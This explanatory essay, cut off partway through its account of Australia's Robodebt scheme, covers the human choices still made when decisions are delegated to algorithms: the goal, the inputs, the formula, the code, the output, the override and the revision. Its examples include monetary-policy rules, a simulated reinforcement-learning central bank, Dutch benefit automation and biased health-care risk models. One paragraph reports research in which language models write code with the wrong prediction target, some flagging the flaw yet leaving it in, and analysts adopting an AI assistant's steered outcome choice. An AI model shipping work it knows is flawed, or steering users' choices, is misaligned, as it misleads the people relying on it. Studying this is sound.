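# Where human discretion remains when monetary and other decisions are delegated to algorithms

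## What handing a decision to an algorithm is supposed to remove

In November 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby called in the New York Times for an "algorithmic Fed", in which an AI system named Milton would run US monetary policy. Fitzgerald (2026), who had campaigned for the idea for nearly two decades, welcomed the essay in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*. US monetary policy is now set by the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), a group of central bankers who meet about eight times a year to argue over the data and vote on the main US interest rate. Milton would replace their vote. It is less clear how much other human discretion would be removed, since someone would still have to tell the system what to aim at, which figures to use and when to stop.

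An algorithm, broadly, is any set of instructions exact enough for a clerk or a machine to follow without interpreting them. Tax offices and benefit agencies already decide most of their cases this way, and some digital currencies issue money on a schedule written in software. The people who set up such systems often want to remove human judgement. This wish is old in economic policy, where the argument that officials should follow rules goes back to at least the 1930s, according to Keech's *Rules, Discretion, and Accountability in Macroeconomic Policymaking* (1992).

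### Two kinds of discretion

Discretion is the freedom to choose among permitted courses of action when no rule settles the matter. *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) compared how lawyers and scholars in other fields use the word and found that the concept has many sides. It helps to separate two of them. Case discretion is the judgement that an official, a judge or a committee uses on one decision at a time, such as whether a driver gets a warning or a ticket, or whether the interest rate goes up this month. Design discretion is the judgement that people use when they build or change a system, and it governs every case the system handles. A programmer who misreads a clause of the law therefore harms everyone to whom it applies in the same way, whereas a caseworker who misreads it harms one applicant.

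Economists use "discretion" more narrowly. In their sense, a central bank acts with discretion if it chooses the best action afresh at each meeting, given the conditions at the time. Walsh (2017) points out in *The Challenges with Rules-Based Policy Implementation* that these choices need not be arbitrary and can be quite systematic. This makes economists' main complaint about discretion strange, because it applies to good policymakers as well as bad ones.

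### The temptation to break a promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a central bank gets worse results if it stays free to choose each time, even if it shares the public's goals and knows exactly what its actions will do. This problem is called time inconsistency, because the plan that is best when a government announces it stops being best once people have acted on it. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built. People build houses there because they know that once the houses stand, the government will find it worthwhile to build dams and levees.

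With inflation the argument runs through wages. Firms and unions sign wage contracts on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls for a while. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which accompanied the economics prize that the two men won that year, puts this into two equations. Suppose, in round numbers, that unemployment sits at 5 percent when inflation matches expectations, that each point of surprise inflation lowers it by one point, and that the central bank would like it to be 4 percent:

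unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

cost = ½ × (unemployment − 4)² + ¼ × inflation²

The bank promises zero inflation. If everyone believes the promise and the bank keeps it, unemployment is 5 percent and the cost is 0.5. Once the contracts are signed, though, the bank can let inflation run at two thirds of a percent, which lowers unemployment to about 4.3 percent and the cost to about 0.17.

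Firms and unions can make this calculation too. If they expect inflation of two thirds of a percent, the bank's best choice becomes 1.1 percent; if they expect 1.1, it becomes 1.4. The process ends at 2 percent, where a further surprise would do the bank as much harm as good. Inflation then matches expectations, unemployment is back at 5 percent, and the bank's loss is 1.5, three times what it would have been if the bank could not break its promise.

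Kydland and Prescott stated that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. They proposed simple rules that Congress would pass as law and that would take effect only after a two-year delay. The delay matters more than the calculation, because a computer that produces an interest rate every month does not reduce the temptation if the bank can reprogram it the same afternoon.

Governments can also address this problem without a formula. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the economist Kenneth Rogoff's proposal to have an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does set monetary policy. In the Academy's example, doubling the weight the banker gives to inflation halves the inflation rate, from 2 percent to 1. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this research when they reformed their central banks. They chose independence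 and clear goals, and left the decisions to people.

The size of the problem is also disputed. If the bank in the example aimed for the 5 percent unemployment it can achieve, both the temptation and the extra inflation would disappear. Walsh cites Narayana Kocherlakota, a former Federal Reserve policymaker, who argues that any such bias is small in the United States, so a strict rule would do harm by stopping the bank from using information the rule leaves out.

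### Friedman's distrust

Milton Friedman, whose first name Mallaby's system shares, had already argued for rules for a different reason. As Kydland and Prescott describe it, his argument rests on how little policymakers know about when their actions take effect and how strongly. A central bank that tightens policy in a boom may end up slowing the economy in the next slump. Friedman proposed the k-percent rule, under which the quantity of money grows by the same percentage every year, whatever happens in the economy.

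His case had a weakness, which Stanley Fischer describes in *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*. A central bank with discretion could choose any policy that a rule could prescribe, so discretion seemed never to do worse. The 1977 argument answered this by showing that people respond to the discretion itself. It gave less support to the k-percent rule in particular. The economics blog Uneasy Money notes a standard objection to fixed money growth. At any given time the public will probably hold either too much cash or too little, and the economy has to keep adjusting to a disturbance that the rule has caused.

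Friedman's kind of distrust persists. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*, from November 2026, observes that credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of about ten, and calls it unwise to set interest rates by any one of them. It adds that earlier in the year the Federal Reserve saw no chance of raising its rate, yet by November it was heading for a second increase.

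### The Taylor rule, and what Taylor wanted from it

The case for fixed money growth also weakened in the 1980s, when the speed at which money changes hands proved unstable in the short run. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, considered a rule that responds to the economy. A policy rule is a formula or fixed instruction that specifies what to do for given data, and his sets the central bank's interest rate from inflation and economic slack. The rate equals inflation plus 2 percentage points, plus half of any excess of inflation over 2 percent, plus half of the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. Each extra point of inflation thus raises the rate by a point and a half, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation.

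The Federal Reserve publishes a version that measures slack by unemployment:

rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + (long-run unemployment − unemployment)

The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Take a neutral rate of 1 percent, inflation of 3 percent, long-run unemployment of 4.2 percent and actual unemployment of 4.3 percent. The sum is 1 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.1, and the rule gives 4.4 percent. Anyone with the same four numbers gets the same answer. But nobody can observe the neutral rate or long-run unemployment; economists have to estimate them. With the 2 percent that Taylor assumed for the neutral rate in 1993, the answer would be 5.4 percent. (Other variants change the weights.)

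Taylor wrote that operating a rule like his "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer", and the oil shock of 1990 shows why. After Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46 in mid-October. Read literally, the rule called for a higher interest rate, since prices would rise by more than output fell. But in the futures market, where traders fix prices for later delivery, oil for December 1991 was only about $4 higher, a sign that the shock would pass. Taylor concluded that raising rates would have been wrong. He also noted that the Federal Reserve departed from the rule after the 1987 stock-market crash by cutting rates to steady the markets, and he thought a simple rule was not enough to go by in such an episode.

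Taylor at first proposed only that the staff include his formula's result in the committee's briefing papers, alongside the forecasts and other material. He opposed pure discretion, by which he meant deciding from scratch each time with no plan for the future. He later went further. In 2016, as Clerc recounts in *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate* (2026), he led a group of economists who backed a law that would make the Federal Reserve choose a rule and justify any departure from it. Even under that law, people would have decided when to depart from the rule. Janet Yellen, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, told her colleagues in 1995 that sensible central banks follow something like the Taylor rule. In 2014 she told Congress, in testimony quoted by Walsh, that committing to a mathematical rule would be "a grave mistake". The two remarks are compatible,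 since a committee can track a formula for years while keeping the right to leave it. In *Rules Versus Discretion* (2017), Taylor concedes that the line between rules and discretion is hard to draw in practice.

### Offices without clerks

One reason to automate public administration is that clerks treat similar cases differently. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002) describes how the Dutch student grants office worked before computers. Officials knew many of the students personally and had wide discretion over grants. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A program that doesn't record whether students sew or own cars can't use those facts, and it gives two students with the same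 data the same grant.

Agencies also automate decisions to make them faster. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that by the mid-2010s computers decided about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns the Dutch filed each year, and that in 2014 they decided 77 percent of child benefit applications. They judge that automation has made these large agencies faster and more equitable, and that individual officials' prejudices no longer affect who gets a benefit. People also hope for less corruption, because an applicant cannot bribe a program, though someone could still bribe whoever maintains it.

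Consistent decisions can ignore relevant circumstances, as Dutch speeding fines show. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Then cameras and a central collection agency took over. Driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast now brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, even if a sign was missing, because the new law made no exception for that.

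Bovens and Zouridis describe how officials at the grants office lost their freedom to decide cases over three stages. At first, officials decided each case and the computer stored the file. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision, and the official, though still formally responsible, in practice pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, so a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Later the typists also began to disappear, as students entered their own data.

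Lawyers, system designers and IT staff still had to turn the law into a program. They chose which definitions to use, what vague terms would mean and which databases to connect. They built their reading of the rules on travel expenses into the grants system as an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. Under the old system, such a mistake would have been one official's view of one file. Case discretion had shrunk almost to nothing, and design discretion, which hardly anyone had noticed, had replaced it.

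It is uncertain how far this applies beyond the Netherlands, or beyond grants and fines. Bovens and Zouridis studied two agencies that process cases in bulk under "if this, then that" laws, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues thought that the shift had continued and that software developers had gained freedom, although ministers and senior managers still had to approve what they built. They also cite research showing that inspectors found ways to protect some of their leeway, and one study of two Dutch cases, which concluded that front-line discretion had become hidden but had not moved.

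The designers may not see themselves as deciding anything. Nouws (2026), in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a Delft dissertation, argues that public servants underestimate their influence on such systems as long as they do not think of themselves as designers. Looking only for the person who signs the decision will therefore miss most of the choices. Whether a system sets interest rates or speeding fines, people shape its results at seven points:

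1. The goal. Someone decides what the system should achieve, and how much of one aim to give up for another, such as jobs for stable prices.
2. The inputs. Someone picks the data, and supplies an estimate where nobody can measure the quantity, as with the neutral rate.
3. The formula. Someone chooses the rule or model that turns the data into a result, and the weights in it.
4. The code. Programmers translate the formula, or the law, into instructions that a machine can run.
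5. The output. Someone settles whether the result is advice or a binding decision, and which score or amount triggers action.
6. The override. Someone decides who may depart from the result, and on what grounds.
7. The revision. Someone holds the power to change the rule later, quickly or, as Kydland and Prescott wanted, only after a long wait.

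## Choosing the goal

Milton, the AI system that Mallaby wants to run US monetary policy, could not choose an interest rate until somebody had given it a way to compare 3 percent inflation with 6 percent unemployment. A committee can leave that comparison vague and settle it meeting by meeting, but people must write an optimising system's objective function, the formula that ranks outcomes, before the system can search for the action with the best score.

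### A simulated central bank

Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) built a small system of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*. They tried nine versions of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, gets a score for each, and comes to favour the ones that scored well. The program can't practise on the real economy, so they simulated one using linear equations that predict each quarter from the one before, with random shocks added. They fitted the equations to quarterly US figures from 1955 to 2025 for inflation, unemployment, the Federal Reserve's interest rate and the output gap (how far production is above or below what the economy can sustain). In each quarter of a simulation lasting up to 20 years, the program in its standard form raises or lowers the rate by half a point or leaves it alone.

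The aim is to keep this quarterly loss as small as possible:

loss = 1.0 × (inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (change in the interest rate)²

Q-learning, a simple method, did best. It keeps a table of 1,512 possible states of the economy and updates an estimate of how well each move turns out in each state. Its average score over a run was −615, where zero would be perfect, while the Taylor rule scored −683 and never moving the rate scored −715. These gaps are small compared with the variation between simulated runs, which had a standard deviation of 310 for Q-learning and 502 for the Taylor rule. Wang and colleagues published average scores for six of the nine learning methods, and the worst of the six, at −786, did clearly worse than never moving the rate. They trained and tested every program in the same simulated economy, so the scores are weak evidence of how well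 any of them would work in a real one that changes.

The 2 percent inflation target came from Federal Reserve policy, and the 4.5 percent unemployment target came from rough estimates of the natural rate. The weights had no such source. Wang and colleagues call them "somewhat arbitrary" and add that other choices might favour other methods. Seventy years of data can show how unemployment responds to a rate rise, but not how much a point of unemployment matters.

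### From 0.5 to 0.4

Suppose the system can reach one of two outcomes, and both require the same rate changes, so the last term cancels out. Outcome A is 3 percent inflation and 4.5 percent unemployment. Outcome B is 2 percent inflation and 6 percent unemployment.

| Weight on unemployment | Loss from A | Loss from B | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 × 1² = 1.0 | 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125 | A |
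| 0.4 | 1.0 × 1² = 1.0 | 0.4 × 1.5² = 0.9 | B |

The preferred option switches when the weight on unemployment is about 0.44. In a US labour force of roughly 170 million, the difference between 4.5 and 6 percent unemployment is about 2.5 million people. Two economists could agree on every fact about the economy and still disagree about whether to put that many people out of work to avoid a point of inflation.

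The rest of the formula contains choices too. Squaring makes a two-point miss four times as bad as a one-point miss. It also makes misses in both directions equally bad, so the formula penalizes 3 percent unemployment as much as 6 percent. The penalty on rate changes is a weak safeguard against frequent moves, because a half-point move adds only 0.025 to the loss. Q-learning's average loss from this term was 0.016, which means it moved the rate in nearly two out of three quarters. Losses also count for 1 percent less with each quarter, so a recession 20 years away matters less than half as much as the same recession today.

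Some comparisons hold across a wide range of weights. Q-learning beat the Taylor rule on inflation (an average loss of 8.63 against 9.85) and roughly tied with it on unemployment (2.62 against 2.56). If both kept behaving as they did, the unemployment weight would have to be around 20 times larger to reverse their order. But training with a different weight would have produced a Q-learning program that behaved differently.

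Other researchers have set different goals for the same job. The simulated central bank in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024) loses points for missing its inflation target and gains them for total production, with no term for unemployment. More production always improves its score, whereas the Stanford formula penalizes unemployment that is too low.

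Choices like these are easy to overlook because of how engineers and economists divide the work. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute the best policy for it. Economists spend more of their effort working out what the objective is. They can try to infer it from past behaviour, but weights inferred from past FOMC votes would only carry forward the judgement of earlier committees, and somebody would have to decide which committees to use.

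### Who chose 2 percent

Congress gave the Federal Reserve three aims without attaching numbers to them: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The FOMC chose the 2 percent inflation target itself and calls it a "judgment" in the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), which it adopted in January 2012 and reaffirmed in January 2026. The target refers to the price index for personal consumption expenditures, but the Stanford team applied it to the consumer price index.

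The committee declines to set a number for employment. It argues that maximum employment can't be measured directly and changes over time, mostly for reasons unrelated to monetary policy. It adds that employment can exceed its estimates of the maximum without necessarily creating risks, so it would not automatically penalise low unemployment as the Stanford formula does. When its aims conflict, it follows "a balanced approach" that considers how far each is from its goal and how long each will take to return. Since the committee gives no official values for the 4.5 and the 0.5 in the Stanford formula, anyone who built Milton would have to make up their own.

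Policymakers also differ over their existing numerical target. Before becoming Federal Reserve chair in May 2026, Kevin Warsh said that he preferred ranges to a single figure and that the numerical definition of price stability would change with the times, as Fox Business reported in *How does Fed chair nominee Kevin Warsh view the central bank's inflation goal?* In July he told reporters, "There is only a target, and it is 2 percent" (Federal Reserve, *Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026).

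In August, with inflation at 3.7 percent, Warsh said that the Fed's "predominant focus" should be on prices and that the employment side was doing well, according to Fortune (2026). The Stanford formula would also put prices first, since it assigns 3.7 percent inflation a penalty of 2.89, the same as for 6.9 percent unemployment. Almost any weights would give that result when one goal is met and the other is badly missed. The weights start to matter if unemployment climbs while inflation is still high. Committee members would then weigh the two goals case by case and could change their minds at the next meeting, whereas a formula's designers would have made that choice years earlier.

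The committee can also revise its goals, and it reviews its statement of them every January. Warsh has set aside one meeting in 2027 and two in 2028 for strategy alone, with no vote on the interest rate, according to The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go*.

### Could a legislature write the formula?

Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, distinguished goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank has goal independence if it sets the final aims of monetary policy, and could decide, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it chooses how to reach its aims. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government specified its goals. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate,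 as under Friedman's k-percent rule, would have neither. The Federal Reserve has instrument independence and considerable goal independence, since it chose both its 2 percent inflation target and what counts as a "balanced" approach to inflation and employment.

Debelle and Fischer thought that elected politicians should set the goals. They reasoned that countries face a trade-off between the depth of recessions and the stability of inflation, and they compared Germany with the United States to show it. Between 1960 and 1992 Germany, whose central bank was famously tough on inflation, had steadier prices but less steady growth. In the disinflations of the early 1980s, Germany lost about 3.6 percent of a year's output for each percentage point that inflation fell, and the United States lost about 1.8 percent. The comparison suggests that a central bank's priorities can lead to large losses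 of output, which is a reason to let voters have a say in them, but it does not isolate the effect of those priorities because the two countries also set wages differently.

Mishkin (2018), an economist at Columbia University, argued that a central bank in a democracy should be "goal dependent" if possible. In Britain, the finance minister sets the inflation target and the Bank of England pursues it. Debelle (2017), in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, called this arrangement close to what he and Fischer had in mind. He cited later work that still found a link between instrument independence and low inflation after adding 20 more years of data. He also acknowledged that for rich countries the case rests mostly on assertion, since nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

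An algorithm would let a legislature write the whole objective function into law. Debelle and Fischer noted that a pure rule would not need an independent central bank, "just a technical institute to implement the rule". Legislating the objective is attractive mainly because representatives would openly debate the trade-off between goals, and voters could see the weight given to each. A statute is also slow to change, as Kydland and Prescott wanted policy rules to be.

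The employment target is harder to set by law. A law that fixed unemployment at 4.5 percent would go out of date because the sustainable rate changes over time, which is why the FOMC sets no fixed number. Legislators would also be tempted to choose a popular figure. If that figure were lower than the economy could sustain, a system that chose its interest rate afresh each quarter would produce higher inflation and no extra jobs, as Kydland and Prescott described. Congress could avoid this by fixing the inflation target and the weights on inflation and unemployment, and leaving experts to estimate sustainable unemployment. Those experts would then hold much of the discretion that the law was meant to remove.

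### Cost or illness

In health care, people often set the goal when they choose what a model predicts. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as regular contact with nurses. By industry estimates in 2019, such tools covered roughly 200 million people a year. One widely used algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Cost was a proxy for illness, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about.

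Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared Black and White patients who had the same risk score from the algorithm. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because access to care was unequal. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

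The researchers reported the bias to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they developed a new target that gave cost less influence by combining predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this cut the bias by 86 percent.

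Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, isolated the effect of the target using synthetic records released by the original team. They trained two models that differed only in whether they predicted costs or chronic conditions. The cost model understated Black patients' illness relative to White patients' by about 0.6 conditions, in a population that averaged 1.35. The illness model reduced that gap to 0.13. The cost model also overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, a gap that disappeared in the illness model. In these synthetic records, the choice of target affected errors by both race and sex.

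Accurately predicting illness may be the wrong goal for an algorithm meant to help patients. A comatose patient on a ventilator is at very high risk but will gain little from a care coordinator's phone call, while someone who has just started insulin may be at lower risk and gain far more. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of ranking 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Some clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. Others switched to ranking them by how much the care management programme would probably reduce that risk. The care teams did not know which ranking they had. When the researchers ranked the same patients both ways, the top thirds of the two lists overlapped by only 20.4 percent.

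Patients at the clinics that switched had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the 188 expected. Halving these visits is a surprisingly large effect for reordering a list, particularly as the teams reached only about 30 percent of the patients. This result is less reliable than the finding that the lists overlap little, because the health system and the care company chose which clinics switched, without randomising, and all but one of the researchers work for that company.

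Analysts who ask an AI model to write a prediction program may leave the choice of target to the model. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 language models avoid a common error. A patient who received intensive care may look low-risk in the records because the care worked, so a program trained on those records can cause the next such patient to be denied that care. Without guidance, the five newest models wrote code that predicted the right target, the risk without the extra help, in 2 percent of health care responses and 23 percent of child welfare responses. In 57 percent of the child welfare responses, they mentioned the problem but left it in the code. When the instructions specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 percent of the programs were right. Analysts do not reliably correct the model's choice themselves.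 Zhang and Coston cite a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 92 percent of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly assigned to favour.

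## Choosing the data that go in

After people have settled on a goal and a formula, someone still has to supply the numbers. The Federal Reserve's published version of the Taylor rule gave an interest rate of 4.4 percent for a neutral rate of 1 percent, inflation of 3 percent, long-run unemployment of 4.2 percent and actual unemployment of 4.3 percent. A reasonable economist could have chosen a different number for three of the four inputs. The table below shows the results of changing one input at a time in the same formula.

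| Input changed | New value | Rate from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.4 |
| Neutral rate | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Neutral rate | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| Inflation | 2.5 | 3.65 |
| Inflation | 3.5 | 5.15 |
| Long-run unemployment | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Long-run unemployment | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Inflation has the largest effect because it enters the formula twice, so each half-point difference in inflation moves the rate by three quarters of a point. Errors can also add up. Someone who picks the low figures for both inflation and the neutral rate gets 3.15 percent, and someone who picks the high figures gets 5.65 percent. A firm with a $1 million loan at a rate that follows the Federal Reserve's would pay $25,000 more a year at the higher rate.

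### Numbers that nobody can observe

Statisticians can measure unemployment by asking a sample of households who is looking for work, but they can't measure long-run unemployment or the neutral rate this way, because these describe how the economy would behave if it were running at a sustainable pace without shocks. Economists have to infer them from other data. If borrowing costs stay the same for a while and spending neither speeds up nor slows down, they conclude that the interest rate is close to neutral. But a stock-market boom or heavy government borrowing might be propping up spending, in which case the true neutral rate is lower than it looks. Similarly, they look for the level of unemployment at which inflation starts to rise, but inflation also rises when oil becomes scarce or a government imposes tariffs.

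A designer can have the system estimate these quantities from past data, but must then choose the statistical model and the years of data it learns from. Two models that fit the past about equally well can give different estimates of the neutral rate.

### Which inflation

Inflation is easier to measure, but there are several measures of it. Headline inflation covers everything that households buy. Core inflation leaves out food and energy, whose prices often swing because of weather or war. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also calculates a trimmed mean, which leaves out the items whose prices moved most in either direction. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026), part of a July report to Congress, gives all three for the year to May 2026 and the year before. The table shows the rule's result for each measure, assuming a neutral rate of 1 percent and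 unemployment at its long-run level.

| Measure | Inflation to May 2025 | Rate from the rule | Inflation to May 2026 | Rate from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.1 | 6.15 |
| Core | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

In the spring of 2025 the three inflation rates were within half a point of each other, so a designer would have thought the choice of measure hardly mattered. A year later they were about two and a half points apart. Over those twelve months, a system that used headline inflation would have raised its interest rate by 2.4 points, while one that used the trimmed mean would have cut it slightly.

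Most of the difference came from energy. Consumer energy prices rose 24 percent over the year, after a conflict in the Middle East severely restricted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. The FOMC defines its target in terms of headline inflation, and households have to pay for petrol. But higher interest rates can't produce oil, and the Federal Reserve notes that core inflation has historically been the better guide to future inflation. Taylor faced this question during the 1990 oil shock and judged from futures prices that the shock would pass. Someone who writes core inflation into a formula judges in advance that every oil shock will pass, though some last. In 2026 the Federal Reserve thought that more expensive fuel and metals were probably already raising the prices of core goods, so a system that used core inflation would have reacted to part of the shock, but late.

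### What the committee knew at the time

Official figures also change after publication, as statisticians replace early estimates with fuller records. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, measured how much this matters for the Taylor rule. Taylor had shown that his formula matched the Federal Reserve's interest rate surprisingly well between 1987 and 1992, but his data included revisions that policymakers could not have seen when they set the rate. Orphanides, a Federal Reserve economist, instead calculated the rule from the forecasts that the Fed's staff had prepared for its rate-setting committee's meetings.

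Taylor's original formula, which uses the output gap, simplifies to 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap. Over the 24 quarters, the average results were:

with the figures available at the time: 1 + 1.5 × 3.46 + 0.5 × (−1.25) = about 5.6 percent

with the figures as revised by late 1994: 1 + 1.5 × 3.76 + 0.5 × (−0.23) = about 6.5 percent

The actual rate averaged 6.8 percent. Anyone looking back from 1994 would therefore have thought that the committee had roughly followed the rule, but if it had really done so, rates would have averaged more than a percentage point lower. In the worst quarter, the two versions of the rule differed by almost 2 points. The revisions also went on for a long time, and a year after a given quarter, the rule's prescribed rate for that quarter had changed by as much as 1.7 points.

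The choice of data also affects how people judge past decisions. In revised data, the Federal Reserve kept rates below the rule in 1992, and some observers explained this as a sensible response to financial strains that were holding back the recovery. Orphanides found that with the data available in 1992, the Fed's rate was above the rule all year. The recovery looked much weaker at the time. The recession had ended in March 1991, but the economists who officially date US recessions did not announce this until December 1992.

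Supporters of rules argue that the public can easily tell when a central bank departs from one, which makes its promise to keep inflation low more believable. Departures are harder to spot if the bank and its critics can disagree about what the rule prescribed. Waiting for the first published figures would not solve the problem, since Orphanides found large revisions long after their release. Unemployment and consumer prices are revised less, but a rule based on unemployment needs an estimate of the long-run unemployment rate. Orphanides argued that economists should test rules on the imperfect data that policymakers would have, not that rules are useless. He made the same case in the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Orphanides 2001).

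The Taylor rule has no instruction for handling data revisions, so an automatic system would need one. Suppose revised figures show that the rate should have been 1.7 points higher a year ago. The system could ignore the mistake and set today's rate from today's data, or it could keep rates higher for a while to make up for it. A committee can decide this when it happens, but a designer has to choose before knowing the size or direction of the mistakes.

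### A month with no data

In the autumn of 2025, a US government shutdown interrupted the collection of official statistics, leaving no unemployment rate for October and no complete consumer price index. In its July 2026 report, the Federal Reserve filled the gaps in unemployment and import prices with the average of the September and November values, a choice it disclosed in notes under the charts.

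This is a sensible way to draw a chart, but it would not have helped a system that had to set an interest rate before the November figure existed. That system would have needed another instruction, such as to reuse the September figure, use a private estimate, leave the rate alone or ask a person. Having no instruction could be worse than having a poor one, because a program might treat the blank as zero unemployment, and the rule in the first example would then give 8.7 percent instead of 4.4.

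A missing price index causes trouble for longer, because yearly inflation is calculated against the same month a year earlier. Suppose the index stood at 100 in September 2025, 100.6 in November 2025 and 103.3 in October 2026. If the designers fill in the missing October 2025 figure with the average of September and November, 100.3, inflation over the year to October 2026 is 3.0 percent. If they reuse the September value, it is 3.3 percent, and the rule's interest rate is almost half a point higher. Both methods are defensible, and whoever chose between them would have affected borrowing costs a year later, perhaps without realising it.

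### When AI changes the estimates

The Axios article *Why AI makes central banking tougher* reports that in July 2026 economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that AI is making the usual indicators harder to interpret. They argued that AI affects both demand and supply, and that some of its effects will be temporary and others permanent. Building data centres raises demand now, especially for computer chips, and rising share prices encourage people to spend. If AI later makes workers much more productive, the economy will be able to produce more, which should lower inflation.

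Some of this already shows up in US data. The Federal Reserve linked rapid price rises for software and computers in early 2026 to demand for chips and other components for data centres. These products are part of core inflation, so leaving out food and energy does not remove the effect. Labour productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle, but the Federal Reserve thought AI's contribution had been modest so far.

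The hardest case for a formula would be a rise in unemployment. If unemployment in the original example rises from 4.3 to 5 percent and long-run unemployment is still 4.2 percent, the rule gives an interest rate of 3.7 percent, a cut that would help people back into work. But if AI has made some people's skills obsolete and long-run unemployment has also risen to 5 percent, the rule gives 4.5 percent. Because the unemployment figure is the same in both cases, someone would have to tell the system which explanation to use, or how to divide the rise between them. Cutting the rate when long-run unemployment has risen could cause inflation, and failing to cut it when long-run unemployment hasn't risen could deepen the slump.

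The Federal Reserve is reconsidering some of its inputs. Warsh, its chair, has set up task forces on inflation, economic data, and how AI affects jobs and productivity. Their reports are due by the end of 2026. If an automatic system were already running, someone would have to decide which of their recommendations to build into it.

### Robodebt

Central banks know that their inputs are estimates, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used accurate figures for yearly income as if they measured fortnightly income. Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office's records showed yearly earnings. The scheme divided the yearly figure by the number of fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher and the person could not show that it was wrong, the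 government demanded money back.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income in those 13 fortnights. The tax office's yearly total of A$26,000 is also correct. Divided by 26, it comes to A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. If, for illustration, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and a total debt of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

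Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The economist Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that when he noticed the problem in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

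#### Who chose the method

Averaging goes back more than 30 years, according to a report on the scheme's origins by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC 2026), which is the source for most of what follows about the officials. Before 2015, however, experienced staff used it only as a last resort, after asking employers and the person concerned what the person had earned and when. These inquiries took time. By late 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had not followed up 866,857 mismatches between tax and benefit records from three financial years, and it could investigate only about 30,000 cases a year.

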